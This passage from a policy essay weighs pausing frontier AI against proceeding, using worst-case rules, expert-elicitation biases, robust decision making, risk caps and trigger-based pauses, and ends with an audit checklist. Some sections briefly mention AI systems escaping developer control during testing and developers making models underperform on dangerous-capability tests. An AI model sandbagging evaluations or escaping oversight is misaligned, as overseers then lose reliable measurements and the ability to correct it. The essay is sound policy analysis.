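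### The same standard for both policies

An analyst who applies different standards to the two policies can make either one win. If the analyst requires evidence for every step of loss of control but admits the pause failures as long as they are possible, proceeding wins by 100 to 0. Reversing the standards makes pausing win by 60 to 0. This is a strong reason to use the same standard for both.

There are serious reasons to treat them differently, though. The Wingspread statement of 1998, a widely quoted version of the precautionary principle, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. Developers are proposing to build systems that have never existed. They can test those systems, whereas nobody can run a trial of a ten-year worldwide pause. A mistaken pause also seems easier to reverse than a mistaken launch.

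But a worldwide pause would also be a new activity, with its own inspectors and penalties, and its supporters are proposing it. In the permanent-ban scenario, governments can't reverse the pause, so an analyst can't exclude that scenario by assuming they could.

These arguments are better reasons for deciding who must supply the evidence than for changing how strong it must be. *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin 2012) models a developer who can pay for a study of a project's hazards before a regulator approves or rejects the project. If the regulator approves unstudied projects, the developer has no reason to pay, because a study costs money and can only turn up grounds for rejection. If the regulator rejects them, a developer who understands this will usually pay for the study when approval is worth enough.

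Governments could require developers to supply evidence about their systems, and advocates of a pause to supply a plan for enforcing and ending it. Analysts would then judge all the evidence by the same standard. This would also uncover more scenarios, since both sides would have a reason to look for weaknesses in their own proposals.

### Dangers missing from the list

No standard can admit a scenario that nobody has suggested. A common remedy is to add a line for "all other causes", but people underestimate what belongs there. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". One group divided 100 imagined failures among these branches. Another group did the same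 with a diagram that omitted the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, and assigned too few failures to "all other problems", which now included the omitted causes.

If the second group had allowed for the three missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" would have matched the first group's total for that branch and those three.

| Participants | Expected in "all other problems" | Actual figure |
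|---|---|---|
| Students | About 47 of 100 | 14 |
| Experienced mechanics | About 44 of 100 | About 22 |

The mechanics knew about ignition faults but overlooked about half of what was missing. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but did not adjust fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left off a list: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure what the "all other" category covers, and they trust the list to be complete. An analyst can guard against all three by asking experts to write their own lists first, defining the "all other" category, and warning them that the list has gaps. These steps matter most when the framing is narrow. A questionnaire that lists six kinds of AI disaster and puts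 war and pandemics under "other" will probably lead experts to underestimate the dangers of a pause.

How an analyst divides the possibilities into listed events also affects the probabilities people assign. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people are biased towards assigning every listed event the same probability. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts showed it too.

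Earlier work by Fox and Rottenstreich suggests that the wording of a question can have the same effect. When asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities and start their estimate of Sunday's chances near one-half. When asked which day will be hottest, they tend to think of seven and start near one-seventh. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of that work, found support for the effect but concluded that it depends more on context than the researchers had expected.

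*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a simple model of this bias, in which a judgement is a weighted average of equal shares and the person's real support for the event. With n listed events and a weight w on equal shares:

Stated probability = w · (1/n) + (1 − w) · (support for the event)

Suppose experts really think that an AI catastrophe has a 6% chance, another catastrophe 6% and no catastrophe 88%, and that w is 0.2 (invented figures). If the form lists those three events, they state 11.5% for each kind of catastrophe. If it splits the AI catastrophe into three routes, making five events, the stated total for AI rises to 16.8% and the figure for the other catastrophe falls to 8.8%. Splitting therefore affects both the probabilities that an analyst might compare with a cut-off and whether each scenario reaches it. The analyst can check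 for this effect by dividing the list differently for different experts and seeing whether the totals change.

Underestimating unlisted dangers, like underestimating listed ones, matters only if the dangers differ between the policies. In the example of the ten-year pause, doubling an unlisted danger from 3% to 6% under both policies would not change the ranking, but an unlisted danger of 12% under pausing and 2% under proceeding would reverse it.

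### Which policy is more exposed to surprise

The important question about unlisted dangers is therefore which policy has more of them. Nobody can count dangers nobody has thought of, but Grant and Quiggin argue that people can learn from past surprises. If decision-makers have often discovered possibilities they had overlooked, and can't recall a list that proved complete, they have good reason to expect that their current list is missing something too.

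In the main model, someone must approve or reject a project that may have a serious hazard she doesn't know about. She can pay for a study that would reveal it. If she considers only the dangers she already knows about, the study looks like a waste of money, so she approves the project without it.

Grant and Quiggin offer two rules for someone who suspects that her list is incomplete. Under the strong version of their precautionary principle, she avoids every strategy that could bring an unfavourable surprise, provided a secure alternative exists. In the model, she rejects the project without studying it, because a study that revealed a hazard would leave her with its cost and no benefit. The modified version also allows a strategy with a fallback that limits the loss, so she can pay for the study and approve the project only if the results are good.

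Here is an example with invented numbers. Approving the project gains 30 if there is no hidden hazard and loses 50 on average if there is one. Doing the study lowers the payoff by 4 and always reveals any hazard.

| Chance of a hidden hazard | Approve without a study | Strong version: reject | Modified version: study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 0 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | −10 | 0 | 11 |

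Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified version of the rule does better than the strong version if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not and a suitable fallback exists. The decision-maker can't make this comparison herself, because she doesn't know the chance of a hazard she hasn't thought of. Only an outside observer with a complete list of hazards could make it, so she has to judge the rule by how well it has worked in similar cases.

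Both versions require a secure policy, meaning one not subject to surprises. Grant and Quiggin accept the critics' point that, without this requirement, the principle might forbid everything. Whether a pause is secure depends on its length and reach. When one leading developer delays a launch for a few months, nearly everything else stays the same, and Bostrom notes that such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban enforced for decades would be almost as unfamiliar as advanced AI, and governments have no experience of running one.

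Proceeding looks more exposed to surprise than a short pause. Each generation of frontier AI is new, and 2026 has already brought behaviour that developers did not intend, including the attack on Hugging Face. Good surprises, such as an unexpected cure, can't improve a policy's worst case. The gap between proceeding and a long worldwide ban is much smaller, because more things could go wrong with the ban each year and the hardware needed to break it may become cheaper.

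The modified principle would let developers build an AI system, study it and stop if the results were bad. This seems to suit AI well, but the fallback works only if the study is safe and finds the danger. If a system much more capable than the OpenAI model that reached the internet in September could escape during testing, stopping afterwards would not limit the loss.

### When neither policy ranks higher

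Anthony DiGiovanni draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same problem. In *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025), he argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone over the long run have no justified reason to prefer pausing AI to continuing, or the reverse. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes his case. A pause gives safety researchers, lawmakers and the public time to prepare, but reckless developers might ignore it, and careful ones might build up unreleased work and then release it all at once.

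According to the reply, DiGiovanni counts one option as better only if it does better in every scenario. That is an extremely strict test, and the conclusion doesn't need it. Bewley's milder rule, which compares expected values under one belief at a time, is enough. Let d be the expected advantage of pausing in the listed scenarios, and let r be its advantage in all the scenarios nobody has listed:

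Total advantage of pausing = d + r

If r could be anything from −m to m, pausing ranks higher only when d is greater than m, and proceeding ranks higher only when d is less than −m. Otherwise the two options are unranked. For someone who cares about the whole future, m could be enormous, because an overlooked effect might last for millions of years.

The argument is weaker for narrower goals. According to the reply, DiGiovanni accepts that an incomplete list is good enough for local goals in familiar areas. A government that wants its citizens to survive the next ten years has a narrower goal than an impartial altruist, so m is smaller, though a worldwide AI pause is hardly a familiar area. The argument also depends on r being able to favour either side. If unlisted dangers mostly come from new technology, as past surprises might suggest, r is more likely to favour the pause. DiGiovanni could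 answer that past surprises are weak evidence about effects centuries from now.

The reply proposes comparing worst cases instead, because it is always possible to say which worst case is less bad, while often no option is best in every scenario. It warns against counting bad scenarios, since the same one can appear several times in different words. It also notes that the worst case people compare is only the worst they have imagined.

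Applying this method to AI, however, produces a tie in the reply's analysis. If developers proceed, they may deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. If they pause, reckless developers may still make that mistake, and the sudden release of delayed work leaves less time to handle it carefully. In the reply, these two outcomes count as equally severe.

The reply suggests looking next at how far practical measures could improve each worst case. It lists testing, monitoring and staged release as measures for proceeding, and new safety tools, agreements and rules as measures for pausing. It doesn't estimate how much any of these would help. Monitoring that caught only some dangerous systems would make the worst case less likely but no less severe, so proceeding and pausing would still tie under maxmin.

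The tie also depends on admitting the scenario in which reckless developers ignore the pause. Someone who thinks inspectors could reliably find every large computing centre might reject that scenario, but would have to show that no developer could build a dangerous system without such a centre.

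## Finding policies that rank well under both framings

A government that pauses AI can also spend more on vaccines, disease monitoring and arms control. The comparisons so far left out that option, and their rankings depended on which dangers the analyst counted. Adding a better policy to the comparison can produce a ranking that holds under both framings.

### A pause with protection against other dangers

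In the ten-year example, the AI hazard is at most 20% now and 12% after the pause. Suppose the background hazard during the pause is at most 14%, as the epidemiologist thought, and safe AI would remove it at once. The pause then has a lowest survival probability of 0.757, below the 0.80 for proceeding. Now suppose a programme of protection cuts the background hazard to 5% (an invented figure):

0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836

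The pause now ranks above proceeding when the analyst counts every danger. It also ranks higher when the analyst counts only AI's dangers, by 0.88 to 0.80, because the programme makes no difference in that case.

Plain maxmin misses this improvement, because even a 5% chance that civilization ends leaves the pause's floor at 0.

A much weaker programme would also work, because the background hazard only has to fall from 14% to below 9.1%, a cut of a little over a third. But if the other dangers stay at 1.5% a year until the programme takes effect, it has to take effect within about 4.4 years.

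For a fair comparison, proceeding should include the same programme. That changes nothing in this example, because safe AI already removes the other dangers. If safe AI removed none of them over the decade, proceeding with protection would be worth 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. Proceeding can't be worth more than 0.80 as long as the programme acts only on the other dangers, so the protected pause still ranks higher.

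The result can fail if the programme also makes AI safer. Better computer security, for example, might protect power grids and make it harder for an AI system to escape its developers' control. Proceeding would win if the programme cut today's AI hazard to below 16.4% and left the later hazard at 12%. If it cut both AI hazards by the same proportion, proceeding would win only if the cut were more than about 42%.

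The combined policy still ranks below proceeding on the epidemiologist's figures for AI (5% now and 3% after the pause), yielding 0.922 compared with 0.95. Adding protection can resolve a disagreement about which dangers to count, but people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still rank the policies differently.

### Several small worlds side by side

An analyst who can't justify a single outcome space can use several and report the ranking in each. In *Cynefin*, French (2017) develops this idea from Savage's small worlds. (Cynefin is a framework that sorts decisions by how well people understand cause and effect.) French generally favours assigning probabilities and maximizing expected utility, but he accepts that some uncertainties are so deep that the plausible probabilities range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Varying the inputs of a single model then shows that very different policies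 could each be best, which does little to help people agree.

His alternative is to build several small worlds and fix the deep uncertainties at a different "interesting" value in each, so that the remaining uncertainties are mild enough for an ordinary analysis. In energy planning, for example, it is deeply uncertain whether anyone will develop large-scale storage, so an analyst can assume that it arrives in one small world and not in another. French and colleagues used this approach for nuclear power in Britain, building decision trees for a range of possible futures.

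The deep uncertainties about an AI pause include how hazardous AI is and how much safe AI would reduce other dangers. The table uses the numbers above to give the lowest survival probability for each of four policies in each of four small worlds.

| Small world | Proceed | Proceed with protection | Pause | Pause with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's dangers only | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
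| All dangers, and safe AI removes the others | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.757 | 0.836 |
| All dangers, and safe AI removes none of the others | 0.688 | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.836 |
| As in the second row, but with AI hazards of 5% now and 3% later | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.834 | 0.922 |

The protected pause is best or tied for best in three of the four small worlds and close to the best in the other. A pause without protection never does better, so anyone who favours a pause has a reason to ask for the protection too, provided its downsides aren't too large.

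Treating three out of four as a score would be a mistake, because French does not claim that the small worlds cover everything that could happen or that they are equally likely. An analyst could add six more in which AI is fairly safe. French usually leaves the final comparison to discussion among experts, the people affected and the decision-makers.

French also points out that Savage's small worlds fit inside one another and all describe the same reality, whereas the ones here are rivals. Nothing in Savage's axioms makes a value from one rival comparable with a value from another. French proposes measuring every judgement against the same randomizing device, such as a fair spinning pointer. Survival probabilities are easy to compare this way, but the value of 60 given to a paused world would have to be measured just as carefully.

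Experts must also sometimes say what they would believe in a world they consider impossible, which is hard. The top row of the table describes such a world, because nobody thinks AI is the only danger civilization faces. An expert asked about the AI hazard "leaving everything else aside" may still take wars and weak governments into account.

### Looking for the conditions under which a policy fails

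Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a more systematic method called robust decision making. The analyst uses a computer model to test a proposed policy under many combinations of assumptions, then finds the combinations in which it does badly and describes them in a few simple conditions. The analyst then revises the policy to deal with those conditions and repeats the test. Decision-makers need to judge only whether the conditions for failure are plausible enough to worry about, so they don't have to agree on probabilities at the start.

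The method often measures failure by regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy. In the table above, the largest regret is 0.148 for proceeding, 0.080 for proceeding with protection, 0.116 for pausing and about 0.03 for pausing with protection.

The ten-year example is simple enough to search by hand. Let h be the AI hazard now and c the share of it that ten years of safety work would remove. With protection, the background hazard is 5%, and safe AI would end it. The protected pause does worse than proceeding if:

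0.95 × [1 − h · (1 − c)] < 1 − h, which means h < 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · c)

| Share of the AI hazard that safety work removes | Protected pause fails if the AI hazard now is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% |
| 40% | 11.6% |
| 60% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 6.2% |

In the running example, the hazard is 20% and safety work removes 40% of it, so the policy passes by a wide margin. If safety work removed only 20% of the hazard, the policy would narrowly fail. At the survey median of 5%, it would fail in every row.

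But a background hazard of 5% over ten years is high. Ord's estimate for dangers other than AI comes to about 0.7% over a decade. At that level, and with safety work that removes 40% of the AI hazard, even an unprotected pause fails only if the AI hazard is below about 1.7%. Based on these failure conditions, a government would need to investigate how dangerous AI is, how much of the danger safety research can remove, and whether the other dangers are much larger than most forecasters think.

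Climate economists have used such methods for longer. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, describes sensitivity analysis as the most common response to deep uncertainty. Researchers change the model, the scenario or an uncertain number and check whether the result holds. The review also classes maxmin and minimax regret as robust methods, but finds that maxmin is often too conservative. As one example, it cites Iverson, who in 2012 applied minimax regret to a standard climate model, treating the climate's sensitivity and the damage from warming as deeply uncertain.

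Applications to AI are newer and are mostly recommendations. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments draw up a broad set of AI scenarios and work out what they would need in each, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency already does for other disasters. Governments could not afford everything on that list, so the proposal gives priority to whatever is useful in many futures and to low-cost protection against the worst ones. It suggests robust decision making as a way to choose. According to the paper, governments without such a process tend to react to whichever risk is in the news. A set of only AI scenarios would still be a narrow framing, however. If an emergency stockpile would help in both an AI crisis and an ordinary pandemic, the analysis would count only its value in the AI crisis.

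In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh uses a less formal test called scenario scrutiny, tracing a proposal's effects step by step through an imagined future. Some proposals that look excellent at first fail it.

Several writers have looked for measures that people with different views of AI could all accept. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States and China jointly prepare ways to verify limits on AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish information about how far AI has automated their research.

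These measures do fairly well under both framings because they delay little or nothing now and make a later pause easier. But they reduce the AI hazard only if somebody uses the new powers in time. If dangerous systems arrived before the inspectors were ready, a government that had adopted these measures would have done little better than one that had gone ahead without them.

### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

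A regulator could also make a promise to each side of the argument: that the danger from AI will stay below a limit, and that safety work won't hold up development for longer than a fixed time. The danger limit comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (for example 70%) and for published safety research (25%)
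- a rule that developers may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research
- a cap on the existential risk from each company, for example 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group thinks the cap is the best of these if assessors can apply it well, because companies could then choose the cheapest way to reduce risk. It admits that 1% a month is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

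Gan's model combines a cap of this kind with the 12-month limit on delay. The hazard at any moment is:

Hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · v] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best system, and v is how fast that capability rises. The first term, h(F), is the danger of running such a system for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

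The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is. Let a be its productivity relative to the level Gan fitted to the scenario. By the end of development, the researchers must have reduced the final system's hazard from h(1) to the ceiling. Even if they have all the computing power, they add at most 0.236·a to S each month, because a company that devotes 20 times as much computing power to safety learns only 2.74 times as fast. The time they need is therefore at least:

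ln[h(1) / ceiling] / (0.236 · a) = 4.05 / (0.236 · a) = 17.2 / a months

When a is below the earlier threshold of 0.57, this minimum exceeds the 30 months allowed. At half the fitted productivity, the minimum is 34.4 months, so the regulator must break one of the promises.

A regulator facing low research productivity could keep the risk ceiling and let the delay grow. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Minimum shares of computing power instead fix the dates, so the risk depends on how productive the research is. If safety research achieved nothing, those minimum shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems.

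Gan's policy is a year of safety work followed by the original schedule. It can meet both promises because he assumes that computing power quadruples in a year, which lets the company then repeat its planned research with an eighth of its computers instead of half.

The policy's risk is 8% at the lowest productivity it can tolerate, compared with 75% at full speed. The ceiling itself contributes little to this reduction, since a developer that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% risk. The policy's risk is low because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time and reaches it only at the end.

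The drawback is that customers receive no AI services until development ends in month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of those services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted level, a milder version would be enough. The company would do only safety work for 7.5 months and then give customers about 39% of its computing power, and the five-year loss would be 4.1%.

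These figures, like Gan's others, depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, including its view that the United States could delay for about a year before a rival caught up.

The model leaves out dangers outside AI, but they would have to be very large to change the ranking. The policy adds one year of exposure to them. With survival probabilities of 0.92 and 0.25, full speed would be the better choice only if that year carried more than a 73% chance of ending civilization. If the full-speed risk were only 5% and the model's other risks shrank in proportion, the threshold would still be 4.7%, well above any yearly rate that forecasters have suggested. On this model's assumptions, a year's delay wins under both framings.

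The lost services could weaken that conclusion, because doctors, epidemiologists and computer security teams would have no access to the company's models for 30 months. Gan counts this as a loss of value to customers, but under a wide framing it might also raise the background hazard. That is a reason to prefer the cheaper version, or to exempt services that protect people.

Rival countries are another omission. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a second country that keeps racing. In that example, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leading country's risk but raises the world's, because most of the delay comes late in development, when the rival can catch up and build very capable systems of its own.

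### Pauses that depend on a trigger

Governments could agree to pause if a warning sign appears, rather than pause now. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a test catches 70% of unsafe systems in time but raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. After any alarm, developers pause for ten years with protection, and the safety work repairs 40% of the unsafe systems. The test's figures are invented.

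| Policy | AI's dangers only | All dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Pause now, with protection | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Pause only after an alarm, with protection | 0.856 | 0.849 |

Pausing now and pausing only if a test raises an alarm both rank above proceeding under both framings. Which pause ranks higher depends on the framing. In most cases where AI is safe, the conditional pause avoids ten years of other dangers, but that advantage disappears if the analyst doesn't count those dangers. When all dangers count, the conditional pause ranks above pausing now only if the test catches at least 53% of unsafe systems.

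The outcome then depends on whether the trigger works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework under which a US government centre must evaluate each frontier model before its release. The evaluators can't block a release, and if they miss their deadline the developer may go ahead, so an understaffed centre would catch very little, however good its tests. The framework also leaves the term "critical safety incident" open. The institute points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents has the same problem, and that four years later nobody has settled which incidents count.

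Developers might also manipulate the measurement. The AI Futures Project worries that companies could make their systems underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the systems further on the tested tasks. It also expects companies to pressure risk assessors, and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could withstand that pressure.

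Even an honest trigger may come too late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. A committee that took three months to confirm an alarm could act too late to prevent most of that danger. Gan also tests a version in which stronger models make safety research more productive but old knowledge loses value. In that version, with a ceiling about three times as high, a 12-month pause meets both requirements only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Starting earlier produces too little useful knowledge, and by a later start the hazard has already passed the ceiling.

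A pause also needs a rule for ending it. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* recognizes that a pause could last too long and leave people exposed to dangers that AI would have helped avert. The campaign group proposes stating in advance when development should resume. But it gives two different conditions, a broad consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely and the ability to build "provably safe AI". Experts could reach a consensus long before anyone had a proof, and a proof might be impossible. If resuming required a proof, the pause could easily become the permanent ban that Bostrom describes.

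The end of a pause might also bring a burst of progress. PauseAI cites a calculation that AI hardware would become at least 16 times as fast for the same money in ten years, so it supports restricting hardware research. Gan finds that a burst can be less harmful than it sounds. Even if safety researchers learn nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario reduces the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because developers then move through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The favourable result also assumes that the danger of each step doesn't grow with speed, an assumption disputed by people who fear a burst.

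International agreements have a further time limit. As computing power grows during a pause, a country that cheats needs less time to catch up, so the others have less time to respond. In Gan's example of two rival powers, this response time falls from 12 months to under six after two years, and both countries would willingly keep to the agreement until about month 19. Sharing verified safety research extends this to two to two and a half years, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. These figures depend on assumed national interests, but all fall far short of ten years. The ten-year pause in the earlier examples would therefore need much cheaper monitoring or limits on the growth of computing power.

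Regular reviews help with some of these problems. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators revise their rules by default as they learn more, and that they plan for companies to evade the rules or campaign against them. An agreement could, for instance, require a decision every six months and state what happens if the parties don't reach one. Staying paused is the natural default under a narrow framing, but it carries its own risks under a wide one, so the review should also cover pandemics, wars and progress in protecting against them.

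### A checklist for auditing a worst-case argument about AI

1. Write down exactly what each policy involves: how long a pause lasts, whom it binds, who enforces it and how it ends.
2. Add combined policies, and give proceeding any protective measure that the pause receives.
3. Apply the rule once to AI's dangers alone and once to all dangers, and publish both rankings.
4. Find every result that looks certain, such as "the world carries on", and ask which catastrophes it could contain.
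5. Admit scenarios by the same standard for both policies, and choose that standard before calculating anything.
6. Split some scenarios, merge others and add a danger that neither policy affects. If the ranking changes, explain why this version of the list is the right one.
7. Put limits on the probabilities, find the point at which the advice changes, and say whether the evidence lies clearly on one side of it.
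8. Check that the worst hazards in the calculation could really occur together.
9. State the conditions under which the recommended policy would fail, and name the measurement that would reveal them.
10. For every trigger, identify who can act on it, how quickly, and what happens if they do nothing.
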